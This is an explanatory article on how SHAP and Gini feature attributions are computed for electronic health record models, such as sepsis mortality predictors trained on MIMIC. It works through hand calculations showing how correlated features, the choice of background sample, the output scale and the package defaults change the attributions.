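# Can SHAP feature attributions be trusted in electronic health record models?

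## Health record data and what a feature attribution claims

An electronic health record (EHR) is the digital record of a patient's tests, drugs, diagnoses and measurements, with their times. Researchers train models on these records to estimate, for instance, the risk that a patient will die in hospital. The models are often too large to understand by reading them, so clinical papers usually add an explanation, most often a feature attribution. A feature is one input to the model, such as the latest creatinine value or whether the patient received a certain drug. An attribution is a number that assigns part of the model's output, or of its overall behaviour, to one feature. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) is a widely used attribution method that applies a formula from game theory to divide a single prediction among the features.

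Explanation methods such as SHAP have become routine in research on sepsis, the life-threatening organ failure that can follow an infection. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction in Intensive Care Unit* (Mazza, Neri and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 75 studies of models that predict death or other outcomes in adults with sepsis. Sixty-four of the studies reported an explanation method, of which SHAP was the most common, but only 27 tested their model on an independent set of patients. Most of the explanations ranked features over the whole patient group. Few studies connected their explanations to a treatment decision or a risk threshold.

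### From a patient's record to a row of numbers

Two public databases supply most of this work. MIMIC (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care) comes from one Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, and 69 of the 75 sepsis studies used some version of it. The current version, which Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2024) released as *MIMIC-IV*, covers 364,627 people, 546,028 hospitalisations and 94,458 intensive care stays between 2008 and 2022. The second, eICU, appeared in 26 of the studies. Pollard, Johnson and colleagues (2018) built it from a Philips telehealth programme for intensive care units and described it in *The eICU Collaborative Research Database, a freely available multi-center database*. eICU holds 200,859 stays by 139,367 patients at 208 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015, according to *Interpretable Recalibration of a Sequential Organ Failure Assessment–Derived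 Score*. Because so many studies use MIMIC, much of what the field has learned about "important" features in sepsis reflects one hospital's testing and prescribing habits.

The entries in such a database differ a good deal in what they record. Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, describe the main kinds:

- Laboratory results carry an identifier for the specimen, because the laboratory often makes several measurements on one tube of blood.
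- Vital signs and other bedside observations carry two times, one for the measurement and one for the moment when staff validated it.
- Orders for scans, drugs, nutrition or consultations carry a date and time but little detail.
- Drugs appear both as prescriptions, which record a request, and as administrations, which staff record by scanning the patient's wristband and the medicine. A separate intensive care system holds the infusions given there, with their rates and times.
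- Diagnoses are billing codes, up to 39 per hospitalisation, that trained coders assign after they have read the signed notes.

The hospital introduced the scanning system between 2014 and 2016. For earlier patients, the database records the infusions given in intensive care, but for drugs on ordinary wards it has mainly prescriptions. An attribution to a feature named "heparin" may therefore refer to a drug the patient received, or only to one a doctor prescribed. A diagnosis code summarises the whole stay, including things nobody knew on the first day. Models still use these codes. For example, the mortality model in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator* takes each admission's diagnosis and procedure codes as inputs, along with age, gender and ethnic group.

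Most models need a table with one row per patient, though some take the measurements as a sequence in time. To build the table, the researcher first picks a time zero, such as admission to intensive care, and a window, such as the first 24 hours. Suppose the laboratory reports creatinine values of 1.1, 1.6 and 2.3 mg/dL in that window. The table might then hold six creatinine features: the last value (2.3), the highest (also 2.3), the mean, the rise (1.2), the number of tests (three) and the hours since the latest test. Mazza and colleagues found that time zero and window varied widely between sepsis studies, so two papers that both rank "creatinine" highly may not be ranking the same quantity.

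### The models, and the score they usually get

The most common models for such tables are tree ensembles. A decision tree sends each patient through a series of yes-or-no splits ("lactate above 4?") to an end point, or leaf, that holds a prediction. A random forest averages many trees, each grown on a random sample of patients with a random choice of features at each split. Boosting adds trees one at a time, fitting each to the errors of the earlier ones. Boosted trees were the main model in 44 of the 75 sepsis studies, and random forests or other ensembles were in another 12.

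A neural network instead passes the inputs through layers of weighted sums, with a simple nonlinear function after each layer. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data. Some networks take a whole sequence of measurements as input. Six of the sepsis studies mainly used deep learning, meaning networks with many layers.

Papers usually score these models by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who has the outcome a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. AUROC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so halving a set of correct predicted risks would make each one wrong by a factor of two without changing the AUROC. Of the 75 studies, 38 reported calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match observed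 frequencies.

An AUROC also depends on both the model and the patient group. Mazza and colleagues cite a model for sepsis patients with liver injury that scored 0.880 on an older version of MIMIC and 0.697 on eICU. A model can rank patients very well by picking up how worried their doctors were, and the AUROC would not reveal this because it measures only the output. This is a large part of why people want attributions.

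### Explaining one patient and ranking features for many

A local attribution concerns one patient's prediction. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the average predicted risk is 10% and one patient's is 15%. SHAP might assign +2 percentage points to age, +4 to blood pressure and −1 to current medications. These three numbers, called SHAP values, add up to the 5-point difference.

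A global attribution describes the model's behaviour over a whole group. The usual SHAP version, mean absolute SHAP, averages the size of a feature's SHAP values over all patients, ignoring their signs. Tree models also have Gini importance, which adds up how much the splits on a feature helped to separate the outcomes during training. Permutation importance is the accuracy a model loses when one feature's values are shuffled among the patients.

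Averaging SHAP values across patients hides information that a doctor may care about. If a feature adds 10 points of risk in one patient out of 50 and nothing in the rest, its mean absolute SHAP is 0.2 points, well below that of a feature that moves every patient's risk by one point. It may still be the main reason for that one patient's prediction. Padmanabhan and colleagues also warn that a feature with a low average can be critical for a subgroup.

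Rankings also mix very different kinds of variable. *Ten key considerations for developing interpretable risk prediction models* cites a study of 52,554 intensive care patients with *E. coli* infections, in which SHAP identified gender, age, sepsis, sedative use and potassium as the most influential predictors. A bar chart displays these in the same way, although they are two facts about the person, a diagnosis, a clinician's decision and a blood result.

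### Why the features move together

Health record features are strongly correlated, for several reasons that tend to pile up in the same patient.

Physiology is the most obvious reason that features in health records are correlated. The kidneys clear both creatinine and urea from the blood, so both rise when the kidneys fail. Filtration rate, the standard measure of kidney function, is tied even more closely to creatinine, because laboratories normally use a formula to calculate it from creatinine instead of measuring it. Overmars, Niemantsverdriet and colleagues (2022) report in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing* that their laboratory in Utrecht switched formulas in 2013, which shifted the distribution of filtration rates in the database. A model that has creatinine, age, sex and filtration rate as inputs has nearly the same information twice.

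The way tests are ordered and run also affects which results occur together. Some tests come only in fixed combinations, such as haemoglobin and haematocrit. Others are reflex tests, which are triggered by another result. The Utrecht laboratory, for example, measures the thyroid hormone free T4 only when TSH is outside its normal range. Doctors also order tests in groups that each hospital can define. In *Characteristics of hospital differences in missing of clinical laboratory test results*, Komamine, Fujimura and colleagues (2021) looked at ten Japanese hospitals and found that one often grouped the liver enzyme ALP with two other liver tests, while another did not. Among patients starting a statin, the share with no ALP result in the previous 90 days ranged from 7.4% to 44.4% across the hospitals. The combinations of results in a record therefore depend partly on local ordering software,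 and they can change when a model moves to a new hospital.

Repeated tests also produce similar features. In the same study, 68.8% of patients starting an antipsychotic had blood glucose results from more than one day in the previous 90 days. Successive results from one person usually resemble each other, and so do the features that researchers compute from them, such as the first, last, highest and mean values.

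Finally, clinicians act on what they find, which changes later readings. For example, they treat low blood pressure with a vasopressor, a drug that raises it, so the next reading is higher. The drug entry is then correlated with both the reading that prompted it and the readings that followed. Overmars and colleagues give a similar example in which the same normal haemoglobin value has different meanings. In a tired patient, it suggests that anaemia is not the cause of the tiredness, but in a badly injured patient who has lost a lot of blood, it most likely reflects successful transfusions.

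### Three readings of one sentence

All this makes it hard to say what an attribution means, even when it is calculated exactly. For example, a reader may take a SHAP plot caption such as "high urea raised this patient's risk" as a claim about what the model computes, what information urea carries, or what causes the outcome.

A made-up model shows how much these can differ. It predicts a 30% risk of death when creatinine is high and 10% when it is normal, and it does not use urea. Creatinine is high in half of all patients, so the average prediction is 20%. Urea is also high in half of all patients, and in nine patients out of ten, both are high or both are normal. The patient in this example has high values on both.

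The sentence is false as a statement about what the model computes. If you change the urea entry from high to normal and run the model again, the prediction stays at 30%.

The claim is true as a statement about information. Among patients with high urea, nine in ten also have high creatinine, so their average prediction is 0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 10% = 28%. Someone who knew only that this patient's urea was high would expect a prediction 8 percentage points above average.

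Interpreted causally, the attribution means that the patient would be less likely to die if something lowered their urea and changed nothing else. Whether that is true is unknown, and no amount of work on this model would settle it. Even a trial of dialysis would not answer the question cleanly, because dialysis also removes potassium and excess fluid.

*On Shapley Credit Allocation for Interpretability* (Basu, 2020) similarly distinguishes observational, model-specific and causal interpretations. In one example, a genotype leads to both smoking and lung cancer, the cancer causes chest pain, and the model uses only genotype and chest pain. An observational attribution can still give smoking some credit because smoking is correlated with the genotype, while a model-specific attribution gives it none. In another example, the genotype leads to smoking, smoking causes the cancer, and the model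 uses only smoking. A model-specific attribution then gives all the credit to smoking, while a causal attribution divides it between smoking and the genotype.

Basu's causal category, though, covers only what caused the *prediction*. If a model uses a variable that has no effect on the disease, that variable can still come out as important in a causal analysis of the model. Clinicians want to know whether changing a variable would alter the patient's outcome, which is a separate question.

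How the software fills in the features it treats as unknown determines which of the first two questions SHAP addresses. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that the two standard methods agree only when the features are independent of each other, and health record features are not. Neither method is wrong in general, and *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues for choosing by purpose. An applicant who wants to know why a model produced a certain decision needs an account of the model, while a biologist looking for the genes behind a trait needs one that follows the relationships in the data. According to Sarpong and Commey, attributions from either method become causal only under further assumptions about how the data arose, and researchers rarely state those assumptions.

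Clinical papers vary in how carefully they describe SHAP values. The methods section of *Comparing risk factors in severe COVID-19 using machine learning* states that "Positive SHAP indicates that the feature increases risk", and describes negative values as a protective or lowering effect. This is a fair description of the method if "risk" means the model's output, but most doctors would read it as a stronger claim, and the word "protective" encourages that reading. *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline*, a study of coronary artery calcium, more carefully presents its SHAP ranking as a result about the fitted model and adds that correlated predictors may share attribution.

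Readers are most tempted to treat a SHAP value as a causal effect when a highly ranked feature is one that people can change. *An AI-driven model for risk stratification and prototype intervention mapping* ranks gait speed among the predictors of cognitive impairment and explains that a high SHAP value means gait speed helps to separate risk levels, not that making someone walk faster would protect them. The same study links its ranking to a module that uses existing guidelines to map modifiable features to interventions. That may be reasonable, but the case for intervening has to come from the evidence behind those guidelines. In sepsis, the difference between an attribution and a causal effect can be even larger. Mazza and colleagues note that vasopressor exposure, one of the predictors that explanations highlight most often, may reflect how ill the patient was, how the treatment was going,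 or confounding by indication, where a treatment appears harmful because sicker patients receive it. A doctor who read the attribution as a cause might withhold the drug from the patients who most need it.

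## How SHAP values are computed for trees and neural networks

SHAP is based on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members when each member's contribution depends on who else takes part. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the rule with a company whose profit depends on which employees come to work. If the employees arrive one at a time, an employee's Shapley value is the change in profit when they arrive, averaged over all possible orders of arrival. SHAP replaces the employees with features and the profit with the model's prediction.

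### The formula and its axioms

Let v(S) be what a set of players S earns without the others. With d players, the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out player i, and |S| is the number of players in S. The second bracket is the rise when i joins S. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before i. Two players can arrive in only two orders, so the formula shrinks to

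φ₁ = ½ [ v(1) − v(none) ] + ½ [ v(1 and 2) − v(2) ]

Shapley proved that no other rule meets four conditions, which *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* (2023) lists as efficiency, symmetry, the null-player property and linearity. Efficiency means that the players' shares add up to v(everyone) minus v(none), so a patient's SHAP values add up to the difference between that patient's prediction and the average prediction. Symmetry means that two players who always contribute equally get equal shares, and the null-player property means that a player who never contributes gets nothing. Linearity means that if one game is the sum of two others, each player's share is the sum of their shares in those two. Software can therefore explain a forest one tree at a time and add up the results.

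Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) brought SHAP to tree models in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, and their main argument for it was a further property, consistency. If a model is changed so that a feature has more effect on the output, that feature's attribution must not go down. To check the rule against intuition, they showed 34 people a small tree in which having both a fever and a cough raised the risk of a disease from an average of 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the two symptoms. The most common answer was 30 each, which matches SHAP. But fever and cough were interchangeable and uncorrelated in that example, so it is weak evidence about cases where inputs carry overlapping information.

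### A model needs a value function first

The Shapley formula needs a value function, v, which is a rule for what the model predicts when only some of the features are known. A clinical model doesn't provide this rule, because it needs a complete row of inputs and cannot run on creatinine alone, so someone has to choose one. Sarpong and Commey call this often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. The Shapley axioms don't help with the choice, because the Shapley value satisfies them for any v.

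Chen and colleagues describe three main versions. In all of them, the known features keep the patient's own values.

Baseline SHAP takes the values of unknown features from a single reference row. This is easy to compute, but the result depends heavily on the row. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the reference is a row of zeros and a linear model uses height, weight and sex. A male patient's sex gets an attribution of 0 if the data code men as 0, but −10 from an equivalent model if the data code men as 1. In a health record, a row of zeros would also include a creatinine of zero, which no living patient has. Using the average patient as the reference avoids the coding problem in a linear model, but the average patient is half male and half female.

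Marginal SHAP replaces the single row with many, called the background sample. To find v(S), the software copies the patient's values for the features in S into every background row, runs the model on each of these hybrids, and averages the predictions. It includes hybrids even when their combinations of values are implausible. This version is also called interventional SHAP because it overwrites entries in the model's input. Chen and colleagues stress that the intervention changes the number given to the model, not what that number measures in the patient.

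Conditional SHAP averages the predictions only over patients who share the known values, so v(S) is the expected prediction given those values. It therefore accounts for the dependence between known and unknown features. In the earlier example of a model that uses creatinine but not urea, the patient has high values for both. Marginal SHAP gives creatinine all 10 points by which the prediction exceeds the average, while conditional SHAP gives 6 to creatinine and 4 to urea. Both methods obey the null-player axiom. Urea is a null player only in the marginal game, because learning its value changes the expected prediction in the conditional game.

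Conditional SHAP is also much harder to compute. If the software conditions on 20 of a patient's laboratory values, it will rarely find another patient with the same 20. Analysts can accept near matches, assume that the features jointly follow a normal distribution, or train a second model to predict the first model's output from incomplete inputs. Chen and colleagues think the last approach is among the more promising, but warn that the accuracy of all these estimates is hard to judge because the true conditional averages are known only in simulated data.

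According to Chen and colleagues, Lundberg and Lee's original 2017 paper defined SHAP with conditional averages, then suggested marginal averages because they were easier to compute. The name SHAP has therefore referred to both versions from the start.

### One tree worked by hand

A made-up tree predicts death in hospital from creatinine and urea, and is trained on 1,000 patients. It first splits on creatinine. Of the 700 patients with low creatinine, 35 die, and the tree does not split them further. It splits the 300 with high creatinine by urea. Of these, 12 of the 60 with low urea die, and 120 of the 240 with high urea die. Among the 700 with low creatinine, 70 also have high urea, but the tree does not use this.

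| Patient group | Patients | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Low creatinine, low urea | 630 | 0.05 |
| Low creatinine, high urea | 70 | 0.05 |
| High creatinine, low urea | 60 | 0.20 |
| High creatinine, high urea | 240 | 0.50 |

The average prediction is (35 + 12 + 120) / 1,000 = 0.167. A patient with high values on both features has a predicted risk of 0.50, so SHAP divides the difference of 0.333 between the two features. In every version below, v(none) is 0.167 and v(both) is 0.50. The versions differ only in v(creatinine), the prediction when creatinine is known to be high and urea is unknown, and v(urea), the reverse.

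Path-dependent TreeSHAP, the original fast method for trees, passes the patient's data down the tree. When it reaches a split on an unknown feature, it follows both branches and weights each by its share of the training patients.

- For v(creatinine), the patient goes to the high-creatinine side. There, 60 of 300 training patients went to the low-urea leaf and 240 to the high-urea leaf, so the value is 0.2 × 0.20 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.440.
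- For v(urea), the first split is on the unknown feature. The value is 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.185.
- Creatinine gets ½ (0.440 − 0.167) + ½ (0.500 − 0.185) = ½ (0.273 + 0.315) = 0.294.
- Urea gets ½ (0.185 − 0.167) + ½ (0.500 − 0.440) = ½ (0.018 + 0.060) = 0.039.

For marginal SHAP, suppose all 1,000 patients serve as the background sample.

- For v(creatinine), every background patient gets a high creatinine and keeps their own urea. Urea is high in 310 of them (240 + 70) and low in 690, so the value is 0.31 × 0.50 + 0.69 × 0.20 = 0.293.
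- For v(urea), every background patient gets a high urea and keeps their own creatinine. That gives 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.50 = 0.185.
- Creatinine gets ½ (0.293 − 0.167) + ½ (0.500 − 0.185) = ½ (0.126 + 0.315) = 0.2205.
- Urea gets ½ (0.185 − 0.167) + ½ (0.500 − 0.293) = ½ (0.018 + 0.207) = 0.1125.

Conditional SHAP looks only at patients who match on the known value.

- For v(creatinine), the average prediction among the 300 patients with high creatinine is 132 / 300 = 0.440.
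- For v(urea), 310 patients have high urea. The tree predicts 0.50 for 240 of them and 0.05 for the other 70, an average of (120 + 3.5) / 310 = 0.398.
- Creatinine gets ½ (0.440 − 0.167) + ½ (0.500 − 0.398) = ½ (0.273 + 0.102) = 0.187.
- Urea gets ½ (0.398 − 0.167) + ½ (0.500 − 0.440) = ½ (0.231 + 0.060) = 0.146.

| Version | v(creatinine) | v(urea) | Credit to creatinine | Credit to urea | Sum |
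|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | 0.440 | 0.185 | 0.294 | 0.039 | 0.333 |
| Marginal SHAP | 0.293 | 0.185 | 0.221 | 0.113 | 0.333 |
| Conditional SHAP | 0.440 | 0.398 | 0.187 | 0.146 | 0.333 |

(The marginal credits are 0.2205 and 0.1125 before rounding, which add up to exactly 0.333.)

For the same patient and the same tree, urea's share of the 0.333 is 12%, 34% or 44%, depending on the version of SHAP. The versions differ only because creatinine and urea are correlated, not because of sampling error or a bug.

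In the path-dependent row, v(creatinine) matches the conditional figure and v(urea) matches the marginal one. These matches depend on the tree's layout, which puts the creatinine split above the urea split. When only creatinine is known, the method uses its value in weighting the urea branches lower down. When only urea is known, the method weights the creatinine branches at the top without using the urea value, so it ignores the fact that a patient with high urea probably has high creatinine too.

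A tree with urea at the top and creatinine below it can give every patient the same prediction as the original tree. Marginal and conditional SHAP values are the same for both trees, but path-dependent TreeSHAP now ranks urea above creatinine. It computes v(creatinine) as 0.293 and v(urea) as 0.398 for the new tree, so creatinine's credit falls from 0.294 to 0.114 and urea's rises from 0.039 to 0.219.

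With these 1,000 patients, a training algorithm would clearly prefer to split on creatinine first. But *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* constructs two trees that compute the same function and whose first splits are almost equally good by the usual training criteria, so training could plausibly produce either one. Path-dependent TreeSHAP still ranks a different feature first for each tree on at least 27% of the data points. The paper also shows that the method does not converge to marginal or conditional SHAP, however large the dataset.

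### How TreeSHAP avoids listing every subset

Two features have four subsets, but 21 features have about 2.1 million and 100 have about 10³⁰. Most clinical models have too many features to evaluate every subset, so TreeSHAP computes SHAP values from the leaves of the trees instead.

For any set S of known features, the fraction of the patient that ends up in a given leaf is a product, with one factor for each feature on the path to it. If the feature is known, its factor is 1 when the patient's value leads towards the leaf and 0 when it leads away. If the feature is unknown, its factor is the share of training patients who took that branch. Features that are not on the path don't affect the product.

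In the original tree, this is how creatinine gets its path-dependent credit:

- At the high-creatinine, high-urea leaf, creatinine's factor goes from 0.3 when unknown to 1 when known. Urea's factor is 0.8 or 1, depending on which feature comes first, and averages 0.9. The leaf contributes 0.50 × (1 − 0.3) × 0.9 = 0.315.
- At the high-creatinine, low-urea leaf, urea's factor is 0.2 when unknown and 0 when known, which averages 0.1. The leaf contributes 0.20 × (1 − 0.3) × 0.1 = 0.014.
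- At the low-creatinine leaf, creatinine's factor goes from 0.7 to 0. The leaf contributes 0.05 × (0 − 0.7) = −0.035.

These add up to 0.294, as before.

On longer paths, the simple average over two orders no longer works, because the weight of a subset in the Shapley formula depends on how many features it contains. The algorithm by Lundberg and colleagues therefore keeps one running total for each subset size as it goes down the tree. A path with ten different features has 1,024 subsets but only 11 subset sizes. One routine updates the totals when the path reaches a new feature. Another removes a feature from the totals when the path splits on that feature again, and when the algorithm calculates each feature's credit at the leaf. The computation per leaf then grows with the square of the tree's depth, instead of doubling with every extra feature. Lundberg and colleagues report explaining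 a prediction from 1,000 trees of depth 10, with 100 input features, in 0.08 seconds.

The second variant, interventional TreeSHAP, computes marginal SHAP by comparing the patient with one background patient at a time. For each feature on the path to a leaf, it checks which of the two patients has a value that leads there. If neither does for some feature, no combination of their values can reach the leaf, so the leaf contributes nothing. If both do, that feature gets no credit from the leaf. For the remaining features, the Shapley weights depend only on how many must come from the patient and how many from the background patient, so again the algorithm doesn't need to list subsets.

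In the example tree, the 1,000 background patients fall into four groups:

| Background patient | Number | Credit to creatinine | Credit to urea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 630 | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Only urea high | 70 | 0.45 | 0 |
| Only creatinine high | 60 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Both high | 240 | 0 | 0 |

Each row is a baseline SHAP calculation, and the weighted averages across rows are the marginal values, 0.2205 and 0.1125. The drawback of this variant is that its running time grows in proportion to the number of background patients. *Understanding Interventional TreeSHAP* (2022) contains the first complete proof that the algorithm works.

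### KernelSHAP and DeepSHAP

KernelSHAP works for any model because it only needs the model's outputs. It draws random subsets S of the features and estimates v(S) for each one by filling in the features outside S from the background sample. It then fits a linear regression that predicts v(S) from which features are in S. The coefficients are the estimated SHAP values.

This works only if the regression weights the subsets correctly. A subset S of d features gets the weight

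(d − 1) / [ C(d, |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ]

where C(d, |S|) is the number of subsets of that size. With four features, each subset of one or three features has a weight of 0.25 and each subset of two has 0.125. The empty and full sets would have infinite weight, so the regression has to match v(none) and v(all) exactly.

In the creatinine and urea example, marginal v(creatinine) is 0.126 above the average and marginal v(urea) is 0.018 above it. The two coefficients must sum to 0.333, which leaves 0.189 that neither feature explains alone. Splitting this equally minimizes the regression's squared error, so creatinine gets 0.126 + 0.0945 = 0.2205 and urea gets 0.018 + 0.0945 = 0.1125, the same values as before.

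With more features, KernelSHAP samples only a tiny fraction of the subsets, so two runs can give different values. To explain one prediction, the KernelSHAP routine in RAPIDS, a software collection for graphics processors, by default evaluates the model 2,048 times plus two more times per feature. For 21 features, that is 2,090 evaluations, compared with 2.1 million subsets. Chen and colleagues compared sampling methods on boosted trees, where they could compute exact SHAP values. A version of KernelSHAP that pairs each subset with its complement converged fastest on datasets with 10 and 79 features, but other methods did better on one with 280. Adding 100 useless features to the smallest dataset slowed the methods down. This matters for health record models, which often have hundreds of inputs that barely affect the prediction for any one patient.

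DeepSHAP is a faster method for neural networks. It builds on DeepLIFT, which compares a patient with one baseline row. DeepLIFT records how much each unit in the network differs between the two and passes credit for the difference in output back through the layers to the inputs. At a nonlinear unit, its usual rule credits every part of the unit's input at the same rate, which is the change in the unit's output divided by the total change in its input. DeepSHAP averages the results over many baseline rows.

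The rule preserves the total but does not always divide it as the Shapley formula would. Suppose a unit starts at −2, adds 2 if creatinine is high and 1 if urea is high, and outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. For a baseline patient with both low, the sum is −2 and the output is 0. For a patient with both high, the sum is 1 and the output is 1. The sum has risen by 3 and the output by 1, so the rule multiplies each feature's contribution to the sum by one third, which gives creatinine 0.67 and urea 0.33. The exact baseline SHAP values are 0.5 each, because neither feature alone would raise the output above 0.

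Chen and colleagues classify the methods by whether they are biased, meaning wrong on average, and whether their results vary from run to run.

| Method | Models | Value function | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional TreeSHAP | Trees | Marginal | Exact for the chosen background sample |
| Path-dependent TreeSHAP | Trees | Its own, meant to approximate conditional | No random error, but biased as an estimate of conditional SHAP |
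| KernelSHAP | Any | Marginal | Right on average, with random error |
| DeepLIFT | Neural networks | Baseline | No random error, but biased |
| DeepSHAP | Neural networks | Marginal | No random error for a fixed background, but biased |

One group of researchers knew of no method for estimating conditional SHAP values that was designed specifically for neural networks. An analyst who wants these values for a neural network has to use a general method, such as training a second model on incomplete inputs.

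### How the background sample changes the result

Marginal SHAP compares a patient with the background sample, so a different sample gives different numbers for the same model and patient. Suppose the background in the example contains only the 300 patients with high creatinine. Their average prediction is 0.44, which leaves only 0.06 to divide. Urea gets all of it, and creatinine gets none because everyone in the comparison has high creatinine. This could be what a kidney specialist wants to know. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest explaining an older man's mortality risk relative to other older men. The high-creatinine background would be a poor choice for a paper about which tests matter in the whole hospital.

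The proportion of deaths in the background also affects the SHAP values. Liu, Ning and colleagues tested this in *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models*, using data from 44,918 patients in MIMIC-III, an older version of the Boston database. They trained a neural network to predict death in hospital from 21 variables, and it reached an AUROC of 0.827. They then ran DeepSHAP with two backgrounds of the same size, one with 8.8% deaths, the rate among all the patients, and one with 50%.

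With the balanced background, creatinine, anion gap, haemoglobin, chloride and temperature moved down the ranking, while lactate, platelets, heart rate and blood pressure moved up. Blood urea nitrogen, age and oxygen saturation kept roughly the same ranks. Liu and colleagues then balanced the set of patients whose predictions they were explaining, and creatinine moved back up. The network was the same throughout, so a reader who saw only one of these charts could easily have misjudged how much the network relied on creatinine.

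They recommend balancing both sets. First, the balanced background removed most of the points that broke the trend in their plots, such as patients whose SHAP value for age did not fit the general pattern of higher risk with age. Second, the top variables in the balanced ranking were more useful. A new network trained on only the top three had an AUROC of 0.747, compared with 0.733 for the top three from the original ranking. The gap nearly disappeared with twelve or more variables.

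Neither reason shows that the balanced values describe the network better. A point that breaks the trend can be correct. In the example tree, high urea has a marginal SHAP value of 0.113 in a patient with high creatinine and 0.009 in a patient with low creatinine, and both values are exact. The AUROC test measures how well a ranking works for choosing variables for a new model, not how well it explains the original one. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that they tested only one trained network.

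They argue that an unbalanced background probably makes SHAP overestimate its values for the patients who died, because the background's average prediction is so low. "Overestimate" seems too strong to me for marginal SHAP, where the background defines the comparison.

If half the background patients in the example had died and the 5% risk held at both levels of urea, the average prediction would rise from 0.167 to 0.254, and the credits would fall to 0.159 for creatinine and 0.087 for urea. Both sets of credits are correct relative to the background patients used to compute them.

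The size of the background also matters, because a small random sample may not represent the patients well. *On Marginal Feature Attributions of Tree-Based Models* notes that the mean squared error typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the sample size. In the example, creatinine's credit of 0.221 has a standard error of about 0.015 with 100 background patients and 0.005 with 1,000. People may be tempted to use far fewer when the method is slow. For larger problems, the documentation of SHAP's KernelSHAP routine suggests summarising the background by clustering or using a single reference value. Using a single value turns marginal SHAP into baseline SHAP. If the reference is a patient with low values on both features, the credits in the example become 0.30 and 0.15, measured from a risk of 0.05.

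### Probabilities, log-odds and rankings

SHAP values are in the units of the model output they explain, which for many clinical models is not a probability. Boosted trees for yes-or-no outcomes usually sum the trees' outputs on the log-odds scale, where a risk p becomes ln(p / (1 − p)). By default, the SHAP package explains models from XGBoost and LightGBM, two common boosting programs, in log-odds, but random forests from the scikit-learn library in probabilities.

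A SHAP value of +1 in log-odds changes the risk by an amount that depends on where the risk started: from 1% to 2.7%, from 10% to 23%, or from 50% to 73%. The explanation starts from the average log-odds, which is easy to misread as the average risk. For two patients with risks of 1% and 50%, the average risk is 25.5%, but the average log-odds corresponds to a risk of about 9%.

The scale can also change how SHAP divides credit between features. If the example tree's predictions are first converted to log-odds, marginal SHAP gives creatinine 1.62 and urea 0.52, which raises creatinine's share of the total from 66% to 76%. Two papers that explain similar models may therefore report different relative importance for the same two tests only because they used different scales.

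Most clinical papers then rank the features by mean absolute SHAP. In the example, the marginal SHAP values on the probability scale are:

| Patient group | Patients | Creatinine | Urea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both low | 630 | −0.081 | −0.036 |
| Only urea high | 70 | −0.126 | 0.009 |
| Only creatinine high | 60 | 0.116 | −0.083 |
| Both high | 240 | 0.221 | 0.113 |

The mean absolute marginal SHAP value across all 1,000 patients is 0.120 for creatinine and 0.055 for urea, so creatinine appears about twice as important. With path-dependent TreeSHAP, the values are 0.142 and 0.042, and creatinine appears more than three times as important. A good part of urea's marginal score comes from the 630 patients with low values on both, even though the tree never uses urea for them. Their urea attribution is −0.036 because some of the hybrids have another patient's high creatinine, and the tree does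 use urea for those hybrids.

### What the shap package does by default

Most researchers compute SHAP values with the Python package shap, so its defaults affect many analyses. For tree models, a setting selects one of the two variants of TreeSHAP. According to the package's documentation, the default since version 0.47 is "auto", which uses the interventional variant if the user supplies background data and the path-dependent variant if not. Version 0.47 came out in March 2025, according to SHAP's *Release notes* (2026). The list of changes for the SHAP 0.53.0 release candidate, from September 2026, shows no change to this default.

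The shortest call to the routine passes only the model and gives path-dependent TreeSHAP. Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu call this the most widely used variant for tree ensembles, in an abstract quoted in PulseAugur's *Quadrature-TreeSHAP offers faster, more stable AI model explanations*. In the example, leaving out the background data would cut urea's credit from 0.113 to 0.039. If a methods section contains only the phrase "we used SHAP with default settings", readers cannot tell whether background data were used.

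The package can explain a boosted model's predictions in probabilities, but according to its documentation, this option currently works only with the interventional variant, so it requires background data. The documentation suggests 100 to 1,000 randomly chosen background rows for that variant. The package sometimes uses only part of the background data a user supplies, and since version 0.52.0, released in May 2026, it logs a message when it does.

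Chen and colleagues recommend that any analysis based on Shapley values report which version of Shapley values it used, the background sample and the estimation method. They recommend that users of sampling methods such as KernelSHAP also discuss whether the estimates converged. Analyses of boosted trees should also report the output scale.

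## How Gini importance is computed and what biases it

Gini importance, also called mean decrease in impurity, is an older way to rank features in tree models. Unlike SHAP, it needs no value function or background sample. It is the default importance measure for random forests, according to *Unbiased variable importance for random forests* (2020), and it takes almost no extra computation because training already produces the numbers it uses. Boosting programs report a similar measure called gain, which adds up reductions in the model's error instead of impurity.

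### From impurity to a ranking

Gini impurity measures how mixed the outcomes are in a group of patients. If a fraction p of the group died, the impurity is 2p(1 − p). This is 0 when all the patients had the same outcome and 0.5 when half of them died.

To grow a tree, the algorithm tries the possible cut points of the candidate features and keeps the split that lowers impurity most. The drop is the impurity of the group before the split minus the size-weighted average impurity of the two new groups. A feature's Gini importance is the sum of the drops from all its splits, each multiplied by the share of training patients who reach that split. For a forest, the software averages each feature's importance over the trees and usually rescales the scores to add up to 100%.

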